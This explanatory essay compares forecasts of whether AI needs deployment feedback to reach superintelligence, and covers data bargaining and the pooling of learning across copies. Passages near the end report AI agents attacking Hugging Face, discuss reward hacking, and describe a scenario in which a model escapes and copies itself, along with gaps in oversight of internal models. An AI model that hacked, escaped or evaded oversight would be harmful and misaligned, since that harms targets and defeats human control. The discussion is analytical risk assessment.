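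The two decades of self-driving development that Narayanan and Kapoor cite are a poor guide to other jobs. Waymo started before modern deep learning and had to develop sensors and maps as well as software. Most office mistakes also aren't fatal. Narayanan told Cotra that OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, was more useful than an agent that shops online, partly because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. He also said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of progress. Driving suggests that this limit is real where mistakes are dangerous. For drafting contracts or preparing accounts, getting permission to see the work may cause more delay.

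### Who would hand over the data?

Davidson is less certain about whether companies would let AI developers use their data than about how long recording it would take. Private data protects many companies from competitors. If a company shares its data with an AI developer, the developer can sell the resulting skill to everyone, including those competitors. He writes that the winning sales pitch for business AI today is "we will never train on your data".

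Davidson's first answer is that companies could sell their data. Suppose a firm expects to earn $50 million from knowledge that only it has, and that an AI trained on its records would be worth $500 million across the economy. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and he suggests that the developer could pay in its own shares. He thinks such deals are rare now because AI can't yet extract much value from the data.

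Some chief executives would refuse because they want to run their own companies, and others would hold out for a larger share. Holding out works better for firms with few competitors. If ten firms have similar records, the developer needs to buy from only one or two, and a firm that refuses loses its advantage once a rival sells its records. TSMC has few real rivals in making the most advanced chips, so it could demand almost any price. This is one reason it matters that Davidson limits his forecast of rapid automation to competitive industries.

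He puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the developer would train a version of its model on one company's data and use it only in that company. Each model would then have less to learn from. In four months, a firm with 20 people in a certain job could record 80 months of work, or about 6.7 years. It would need 15 years to reach Davidson's 300 years of work. The four months of recordings would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but far too little for today's methods.

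Davidson lists several ways in which even these deals could fail. Firms may not trust the developer to keep its promise, and employees may resist training their replacements. The law may restrict the use of customers' data, though he doubts this would be a serious obstacle. Companies run by people may also be slow, but he argues that once one company in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others will find it very hard to avoid doing the same.

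### What companies have bought so far

The known programmes of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid the problem of permission by recreating work outside the firms that normally do it. Mechanize builds practice tasks, OpenAI has reportedly hired former bankers for Project Mercury, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, has moved from large crowds of casual workers towards credentialed experts. The developer doesn't need a bank's records, but it also doesn't learn what happened after a bank acted on a financial model.

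The clearest case of a model being trained on work records is Grok 4.5, which was trained partly on Cursor's data before SpaceX bought Cursor. This resembles Davidson's sale, except that the records described work done by Cursor's customers, while the money went to Cursor's owners. Software suppliers may therefore become an easier source of data than the firms that use their products, where their contracts allow it.

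Reed thinks holders of data have far more power than they realise. He says Ukraine already uses this power, and thinks Europe's long history in science and industry could give it a similar advantage. He also suggests that AI laboratories may stop asking for data and instead enter industries themselves, one at a time, running the whole business. Workers in the factories he imagines would wear cameras and motion sensors.

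Alphabet already does something like this with Waymo, which runs its own taxis instead of licensing software to taxi companies and asking for their records. Waymo therefore doesn't need another company's permission to get the data, but it still had to wait for its cars to encounter roadworks. Similarly, a laboratory that bought an accounting firm would see every file on the first day, but would still wait months to find out which tax returns the authorities questioned.

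### How much feedback does adoption produce?

Without deals like these, developers depend on ordinary use of their products. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path of a new technology into four stages: invention of a method, innovation (turning it into products), adoption by particular people or firms, and diffusion, in which use spreads and workplaces, laws and habits adapt. They argue that innovation and diffusion feed each other, so slow diffusion also slows product development. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around production lines.

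Some areas are slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what an individual will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In healthcare, AI systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

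Adoption figures can overstate how much feedback AI use provides. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Use has grown in the two years since, but adoption figures still count people who ask a chatbot one question a month and provide almost nothing to learn from.

Hours of use are a better measure, though they also overstate the feedback. If AI assists with 2% of work hours, which is within that range, a workforce of about 160 million does 3.2 million working years of AI-assisted work each year. If developers are allowed to train on a quarter of that work and can find out the result in a tenth of those cases (both shares are invented), they would have 80,000 working years of usable feedback annually, enough to give about 270 jobs the 300 years each that Davidson imagines.

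So total feedback could be ample even at modest levels of adoption. But people use AI most where it already works, as in programming, and stop asking it to do things it does badly. A developer would therefore collect a great deal of feedback on a few occupations and hardly any on the jobs that its models most need to learn. Small and medium-sized firms employ 60% of the world's workers, but the *International AI Safety Report* describes them as short of the expertise and money to adopt AI.

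The choice of measure matters even within one company. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that California's regulator counted a record 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, but that the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. The cars still learn about roadworks from those empty miles, even though the miles are useless as a measure of adoption.

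## How would the need for feedback change the path to superintelligence?

Slow adoption delays superintelligence only if AI has to learn from the economy to get there, and forecasters disagree about whether it does. Some think a company could do nearly all the necessary work inside its own laboratory. Davidson thinks AI will need the outside world to learn particular jobs, but not to improve itself. Patel thinks learning on the job might be enough to make AI superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to spread progress over decades.

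### Superintelligence without customers

The most detailed laboratory scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that can do its best programmer's job faster and more cheaply. By August it has one that is better than any person at AI research, and by December one that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The forecasters chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought progress that year could be about five times slower or faster.

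The scenario does include learning during use. OpenBrain never really finishes training Agent-2, its model of January 2027. Every day it updates the weights with data that the previous day's version generated. It also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. In a reply to Patel that appears in thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Kokotajlo said that the company adds a round of training every week, and later every day, with a growing share of real data from the job.

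That job is mostly OpenBrain's own research. The company keeps Agent-2 and its successor, Agent-3, for itself. It sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 from July 2027, but the next advance comes from Agent-3's research, not from customers. Kokotajlo and Patel both expect AI to learn on the job, but they disagree about whether one employer is enough.

OpenBrain also needs a way to tell whether its models are improving at work that a program can't check. It relies on iterated distillation and amplification, which Davidson also suggests. In this method, each model learns to quickly reach the best answers that its predecessor found by thinking for a long time. This works well when answers are clearly right or wrong. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 models will also judge less clear-cut work well enough, and Reed's doubts about whether a laboratory can recognise improvement matter most for this assumption.

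AI 2027 acknowledges that research taste is hard to train because results take longer to arrive and there is less data. In the scenario, OpenBrain tries to solve this by giving a thousand copies of its AI a few hundred processors and some open research problems, with higher scores for more impressive results. But an AI that is still learning research taste may be a poor judge of which results are impressive.

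Reed complains that such stories read as though AI's unevenness simply ends once it can do AI research. The scenario does offer a reason, which is that automated researchers find better learning methods. Its forecasting method, however, leaves little room for waiting. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need and then shorten that according to how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose a step would take people 20 years and AI makes research 50 times as fast. The step then takes about five months. But if one of those 20 years consists of waiting for results from outside the laboratory, which AI can't hurry, the step takes

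19/50 + 1 ≈ 1.4 years

or about 17 months. A fairly small dependence on the outside world could therefore take up most of the time.

In July 2025 the forecasters moved their median date for the superhuman programmer a year and a half later. Transformer reports that Kokotajlo extended his timelines by a few years and has since shortened them by 11 months.

### Research first, then jobs

Davidson agrees that the intelligence explosion could happen inside a data centre, but thinks it would leave AI untrained for most jobs. His Forethought essay gives no calendar dates and instead counts from AI-human parity, when a company's AIs match its human researchers. He thinks the AIs and researchers together might then make ten times as much progress as the researchers alone, because they are good at different things.

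He estimates that the explosion would take one or two years, depending on data shortages, and that AI would learn most work in competitive industries about a year later, or two to three years after parity. However, he thinks data shortages might significantly delay parity itself. A need for feedback could therefore make the explosion start later, even if it did little to slow it afterwards.

Greenblatt gave dates for a similar sequence on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His median was around 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research, and around 2033 for an AI that beats everyone at learning and doing any job. Once he saw AI research fully automated, though, he would expect the second milestone within about a year. The medians are further apart than that because each summarises a separate range of possible dates. He expects AI to replace Patel's video editors at about the time it automates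 AI research.

### A mind that can learn any job

Patel's route doesn't require automated research. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn on the job as humans do, which he considers very important. In a later essay he argues that every job involves a hundred small things a day that call for judgement and local knowledge, so nobody can automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills.

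Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has a similar view. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that the term "artificial general intelligence" had misled people, because humans don't fit it. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up for it by continuing to learn. He therefore expects SSI to produce something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little and still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. He thought an AI that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was five to twenty years away.

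Sutskever thinks such a learner is possible because people also learn mathematics and programming well. Evolution may have prepared us to walk and see, but it couldn't have prepared us to program, so he infers that people have some better general method of learning. He wouldn't say what he thinks that method is. He also allowed that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make such a learner harder to build.

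SSI had no product at the time, and Sutskever thought it might work on superintelligence without selling anything first. Even then, he expected to release the system gradually. A company can therefore build a system that can learn before it has any customers, and still depend on customers for nearly everything the system learns afterward.

### How copies could pool what they learn

A person who learns a job keeps most of the skill to herself. Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" depends on AI being different in this respect. His essay doesn't specify a method, but the simplest one would work like this:

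1. A company puts many copies of one model, all with the same weights, into different jobs.
2. Each copy does its work and finds out, from results or corrections, what went well and what went badly.
3. The company calculates how each copy's experience should change the weights.
4. It averages those changes and applies the average to the model.
5. It tests the new version and sends it to every workplace, where the cycle starts again.

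With K copies, the fourth step is

θ′ = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here θ is the old weights, θ′ the new ones, η the size of the update, and g the direction in which changing the weights would most worsen one copy's results. Averaging makes sense because every copy started from the same weights. For a single step, it gives the same change as gathering all the records in one place and training on them together. People can't average what they learn in this way because no two brains have the same wiring.

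AIs can share experience through memory as well as weights. In *AI 2027*, agents store memories as lists of numbers, and all the agents in one company or line of work can use the same memory bank. Patel also told Greenblatt that pooling already happens with human involvement, when an AI company notices that a business has a valuable skill and trains its model to do the same thing. He expects that process to become much more automatic.

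The second step is probably the hardest technically. In a reply that thezvi also reprints, Greenblatt suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning could do the same for AI. AI is currently worse than people at judging its own work accurately and learns less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. Pooling would make misjudgements more serious, because a model that misread a client's silence as approval could spread that habit to every workplace, while an employee who made the same mistake would pick up the habit only herself.

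Lessons can also conflict. Lessons from a firm that wants blunt emails and a firm that wants polite ones would push the same weights in opposite directions, so the AI company would need to separate general skills from local customs. Pooling lessons also requires the firms' permission. The exclusive deals that Davidson thinks companies are most likely to accept would stop one firm's lessons from reaching anyone else. Such deals would help AI spread but remove the advantage of pooling, which Patel's explosion depends on.

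### Slow at first, then fast

If AI needs to learn from its jobs, wide adoption would speed up its learning. If one job takes 300 working years of experience to learn, as Davidson's figure has it, a single copy working human hours would need 300 years, a thousand copies would need under four months, and 100,000 copies would need about a day. This counts only the time to collect experience, and more copies wouldn't make a court rule sooner on a contract. Copies are cheap compared with trained employees, and in the AI 2027 scenario OpenBrain runs 200,000 of them in March 2027.

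The need for feedback could delay the start of rapid progress and then make progress faster than a laboratory could manage alone. Employers have little reason to hire an AI that learns poorly, and an AI that nobody hires gets no experience on the job. Once an AI is good enough to hire, it learns more as more employers use it, which makes still more employers want it.

Patel asked Sutskever whether he expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible but that he couldn't say how rapid. He said companies would be under strong pressure to use such an efficient worker, but the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He also said that regulation might stop deployment and that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster.

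Waiting for feedback could also delay superintelligence by much longer than the wait itself if it pushes the decisive step past 2030. Patel thinks the computing power used to train leading models, which grows more than fourfold a year, can't keep growing that fast after about 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, so the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall sharply.

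Kokotajlo and Patel disagree less than this suggests. Kokotajlo thought Patel's tax milestone roughly corresponded to the superhuman programmer, which he had come to expect in early 2028. They seriously disagreed about when AI would learn on the job. Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated research to produce within a year the inventions that people would have made by 2032.

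Past inventions don't settle how long this one would take. Patel points out that the idea of training models on checkable problems seems simple in retrospect, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. thezvi answers that full implementation took only about four months once researchers knew the idea worked. Both may be right, and it is hard to predict when researchers will find a missing idea.

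### Decades of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor share Patel's view that AI now has to learn by doing, but expect much slower change than he does. According to Prospect, they think AI will take decades, not months, to transform most fields even if language models keep improving quickly.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI can pool what it learns across firms and sectors. Patel assumes that what a copy learns in one firm will help it in others. Narayanan and Kapoor think each sector or firm may have to go through its own learning. Waymo's experience supports their view to some extent, since the company has needed many years even though a lesson from one of its cars can reach the whole fleet. But Waymo has used methods that need far more examples than a person does, so we can't infer from its record how fast an efficient learner would improve.

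Narayanan suggests a different measure for each stage of a technology, with benchmarks for new methods, studies of users' performance for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for wider effects. On his slide, the 2024 level of use corresponds to a rise in labour productivity of only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. A model can pass a benchmark long before its effects appear in economic statistics.

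The dates below refer to different events. An AI could exceed people at everything in a laboratory in 2027, and hospitals could still take until the 2040s to reorganise around it. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that picture. According to Second Thoughts, they also think AI is unlikely to become powerful enough to escape human control.

| Who | What they expect, and when | What would count against it |
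|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in December 2027, with wide uncertainty | AI outclasses every AI researcher for years but stays poor at work that no program can check |
| Davidson | AI does most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion | A new method learns unfamiliar digital tasks as quickly as people do, but needs far more examples for real jobs |
| Patel | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns white-collar work as people do, possibly followed by an explosion through deployment | Copies improve in their own workplaces, but pooling their lessons helps little in others |
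| Sutskever | A learner as good as a person, and then superhuman, between 2030 and 2045 | Broad superhuman skill arrives before any wide deployment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades before AI transforms most fields | Productivity jumps across many sectors within a few years of a capable system's release |

Elapsed time alone won't soon show whether the scenario in *AI 2027* is right. If its year of progress could run five times faster or slower, that progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

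### Does AI need the skills it can't practise?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel told Greenblatt that he worried most about an AI that could do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did, and that he couldn't see how a company would train one without real-world data. Greenblatt expected training to transfer fairly well to such skills, but said they might not matter. He argued that AIs that were very good at designing chips and robots, building chip factories and running production could begin an "industrial explosion". They would build far more computing power, and could train further AIs for other fields with whatever data those fields had.

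Patel restated the argument with an example. Someone who went back to the 18th century and could build steamships, telegraphs and the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, would transform that world without being any good at Westminster politics. Greenblatt agreed that this was basically his point.

The analogy makes the task look too easy, because the visitor arrives with designs known to work, while an AI would have to find designs nobody has built. Engineers improved steam engines over decades of use in mines and mills, and chipmakers learn from what goes wrong on the production line. Several of the skills on Greenblatt's list are therefore also learned outside the laboratory, and TSMC is one of Reed's own examples of slow data collection. Patel noted that people can already do quite a lot with remotely controlled robots, while AI can't yet operate them as well.

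Still, if Greenblatt is right, AI would have to learn from much less of the world. It would need the cooperation of some chip makers, robot makers and factories, but it wouldn't need to practise on voters, investors and juries. Factories also give clearer feedback than elections, because tests can show whether a chip works.

Causing serious harm would take even less. In *AI 2027*, the same training that teaches Agent-1 to program and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They didn't need to know how to run a company or win over a politician to do it. Patel and Greenblatt discussed whether this kind of reward hacking could grow into something worse.

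To take control and keep it, an AI would probably have to learn to deal with people. The scenario's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself, but doubts how well it would do over the following weeks. Reed thinks an AI that broke out of a data centre would be like him in the second round of the board game Twilight Imperium, with its fleets destroyed and its supposed allies invading. He calls that forecast optimistic. This is a reasonable argument against an easy takeover, but it is little reassurance about hacking or weapons design, where an AI may do great damage before it has learned to deal with people.

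### Rules for models that stay inside laboratories

Companies' safety rules once concentrated on whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 and 2025 attention moved to whether it could do AI research, and several policy groups began to study the risks of models that companies use only internally. Reed thinks this growing focus "may well be misplaced". If models gain broad ability from customers' use, he expects the next phase of progress to be a laborious process of deployment and data collection, which outsiders could watch.

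One objection to this is his own exception for coding, where AI companies are their own customers. Coding, AI research and hacking could therefore advance furthest before the public saw them, even if outsiders saw AI lawyers coming years ahead. Those three are also the skills that internal oversight is meant to catch.

*AI 2027* gives a small example of how oversight could fail. OpenBrain promises to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders. The British government therefore learns nothing about a model even though thousands of copies of it are already doing research. Rules that apply only at release would have this gap even if Reed were right about everything else.

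If governments watch internal models and Reed is right, they will have spent some effort on a danger that was smaller than they thought. But if they stop watching and he is wrong, they may learn about a much more capable system only after it exists. Reed says his conclusion would be great news and tells readers to discount his argument for wishful thinking. He also doesn't think the world will look normal in 50 years.

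If he is right that AI needs deployment to become broadly capable, governments could also slow the growth of its abilities, as well as its effects on jobs, by limiting where companies may use it. But such limits would also harm safety. Patel argued to Sutskever that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, found the failures and corrected them. Sutskever said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI early and in stages, because people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. For example, keeping AI out of hospitals would slow its progress in medicine and limit what doctors learn about its mistakes.

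### The bargaining power of data-holders

Reed urges data-holders, and Europe in particular, to use the bargaining power their records would give them if the sceptics are right. How long this power lasts depends on how efficiently AI learns. A firm with 20 people in a job would take 15 years to record the 300 working years that Davidson imagines, so a developer that needed that much would have to get records from dozens of firms, which could bargain together. If it needed only one working year, one such firm could supply it in under three weeks, and the other firms' refusals wouldn't matter. Only a data-holder without close rivals, such as TSMC, would then keep its power.

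This suggests that firms should sell their records early, before learning methods improve. But Forethought's argument about prices suggests the opposite, because a better learner could earn more from the same records, so a developer could pay more for them. A firm with unusual records might therefore gain by waiting, while a firm with ordinary ones would lose.

Europe can't bargain as a single party because its data belongs to individual hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies. These organizations would have to negotiate together or persuade governments to set common terms. Otherwise a developer could approach the one most in need of money.

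AI companies could also collect their own data by entering the data-holders' industries, as Reed suggests. He cites David Oks's view that AI is more likely to displace workers through new, fully automated firms than through existing employers. A manufacturer that refused to sell its records might then face a rival that had collected its own. Building such a rival would take time and a great deal of money, so refusing could still protect the manufacturer for some years.

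Fresh data may be worth more than old data if, as Bradley argues, work changes in response to AI. An organisation that sells its archive gets paid once, but one that lets a developer watch its current work can bargain again the following year because it can withdraw permission.
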